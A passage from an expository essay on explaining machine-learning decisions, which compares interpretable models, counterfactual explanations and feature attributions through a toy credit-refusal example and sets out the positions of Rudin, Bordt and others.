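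For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and classify it by the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a user may not know whether two patches match in colour or in shape. This option is not available for large language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept that no interpretable design is known for many modern models and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

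### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care less about the reasons than about what would have changed the decision. The toy lender's applicant, who has an income of 2 and savings of 3, would have reached the cut-off of 8 with an income of 2.67 or savings of 4. Bordt and colleagues regard such counterfactuals as one of the few kinds of post-hoc explanation that have a clear meaning and that people can understand without special training.

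These are only two of infinitely many answers, since any income and savings that multiply to 8 would do. Software usually looks for the smallest change, but "smallest" can be defined in several ways. Suppose one unit of income is £15,000 a year and one unit of savings is £5,000.

| Meaning of "smallest" | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest straight-line distance, in standard deviations | 2.42 | 3.31 |
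| One feature only, in standard deviations | 2.67 | 3 |
| Fewest pounds | 2 | 4 |

She would need to save another £5,000 under the last row, or earn another £10,000 a year under the middle row. Which is easier depends on her circumstances, and the lender's data may not cover them. Rudin makes this objection to counterfactuals in general. A program can also propose an impossible change, such as becoming younger, unless someone specifies which features are fixed.

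Offering several different counterfactuals lets applicants choose a realistic one. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite DiCE, a program that generates such sets. But the lender decides which ones to show, and a long list would be hard to use. Most applicants would probably benefit more from seeing both the main reasons and one or two changes that the lender has tested on the model than from seeing only the reasons or only the changes.

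### Whether to keep using attributions

Rudin would stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would make any organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A supervisor could enforce the milder rule without first deciding what makes a good explanation. But a firm that prefers its black box has little incentive to build an accurate interpretable alternative, although Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to encourage it to try.

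In medicine, some critics would rely on validation rather than explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* presents their argument that clinicians care more about whether a system is accurate and well tested than about how it reaches its outputs. It adds that clinicians may mistake correlations in an explanation for causes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that many explanation methods can add uncertainty. The argument for relying on validation is weaker for credit, because good average accuracy gives a doctor grounds for relying on a system, but a refused applicant can't use it to find out whether her file contains an error.

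Bordt and colleagues would keep attributions but treat them as statistics, each of which needs a stated question. Nobody would run a benchmark to decide whether the mean or the median is the better summary, because everyone knows what each describes. Definitions of importance have diverged, so the attribution methods can't all be measuring the same thing. By contrast, several independent definitions of what a computer can calculate turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they had captured the idea.

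On this view, an analyst who wants to know whether a lender discriminates should calculate a fairness measure directly instead of searching Shapley values for signs of discrimination. Bordt and colleagues also expect attributions to be useful mainly to experts. Scientists often misread even p-values, which have an agreed definition.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether guarantees of simplicity or stability would make local explanations fit for audits and high-risk uses, or whether people should stop using them for these purposes.

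These positions conflict less over the refused applicant than they seem to. The view that attributions are statistics for experts doesn't support sending her a list of Shapley values. The lender's analysts could use the values to find candidate reasons, test those reasons on the model, and send her only the ones that pass, along with a counterfactual. Rudin would object that an interpretable model makes these steps unnecessary. She may well be right for a table of credit data, and the lender can check by training such a model.
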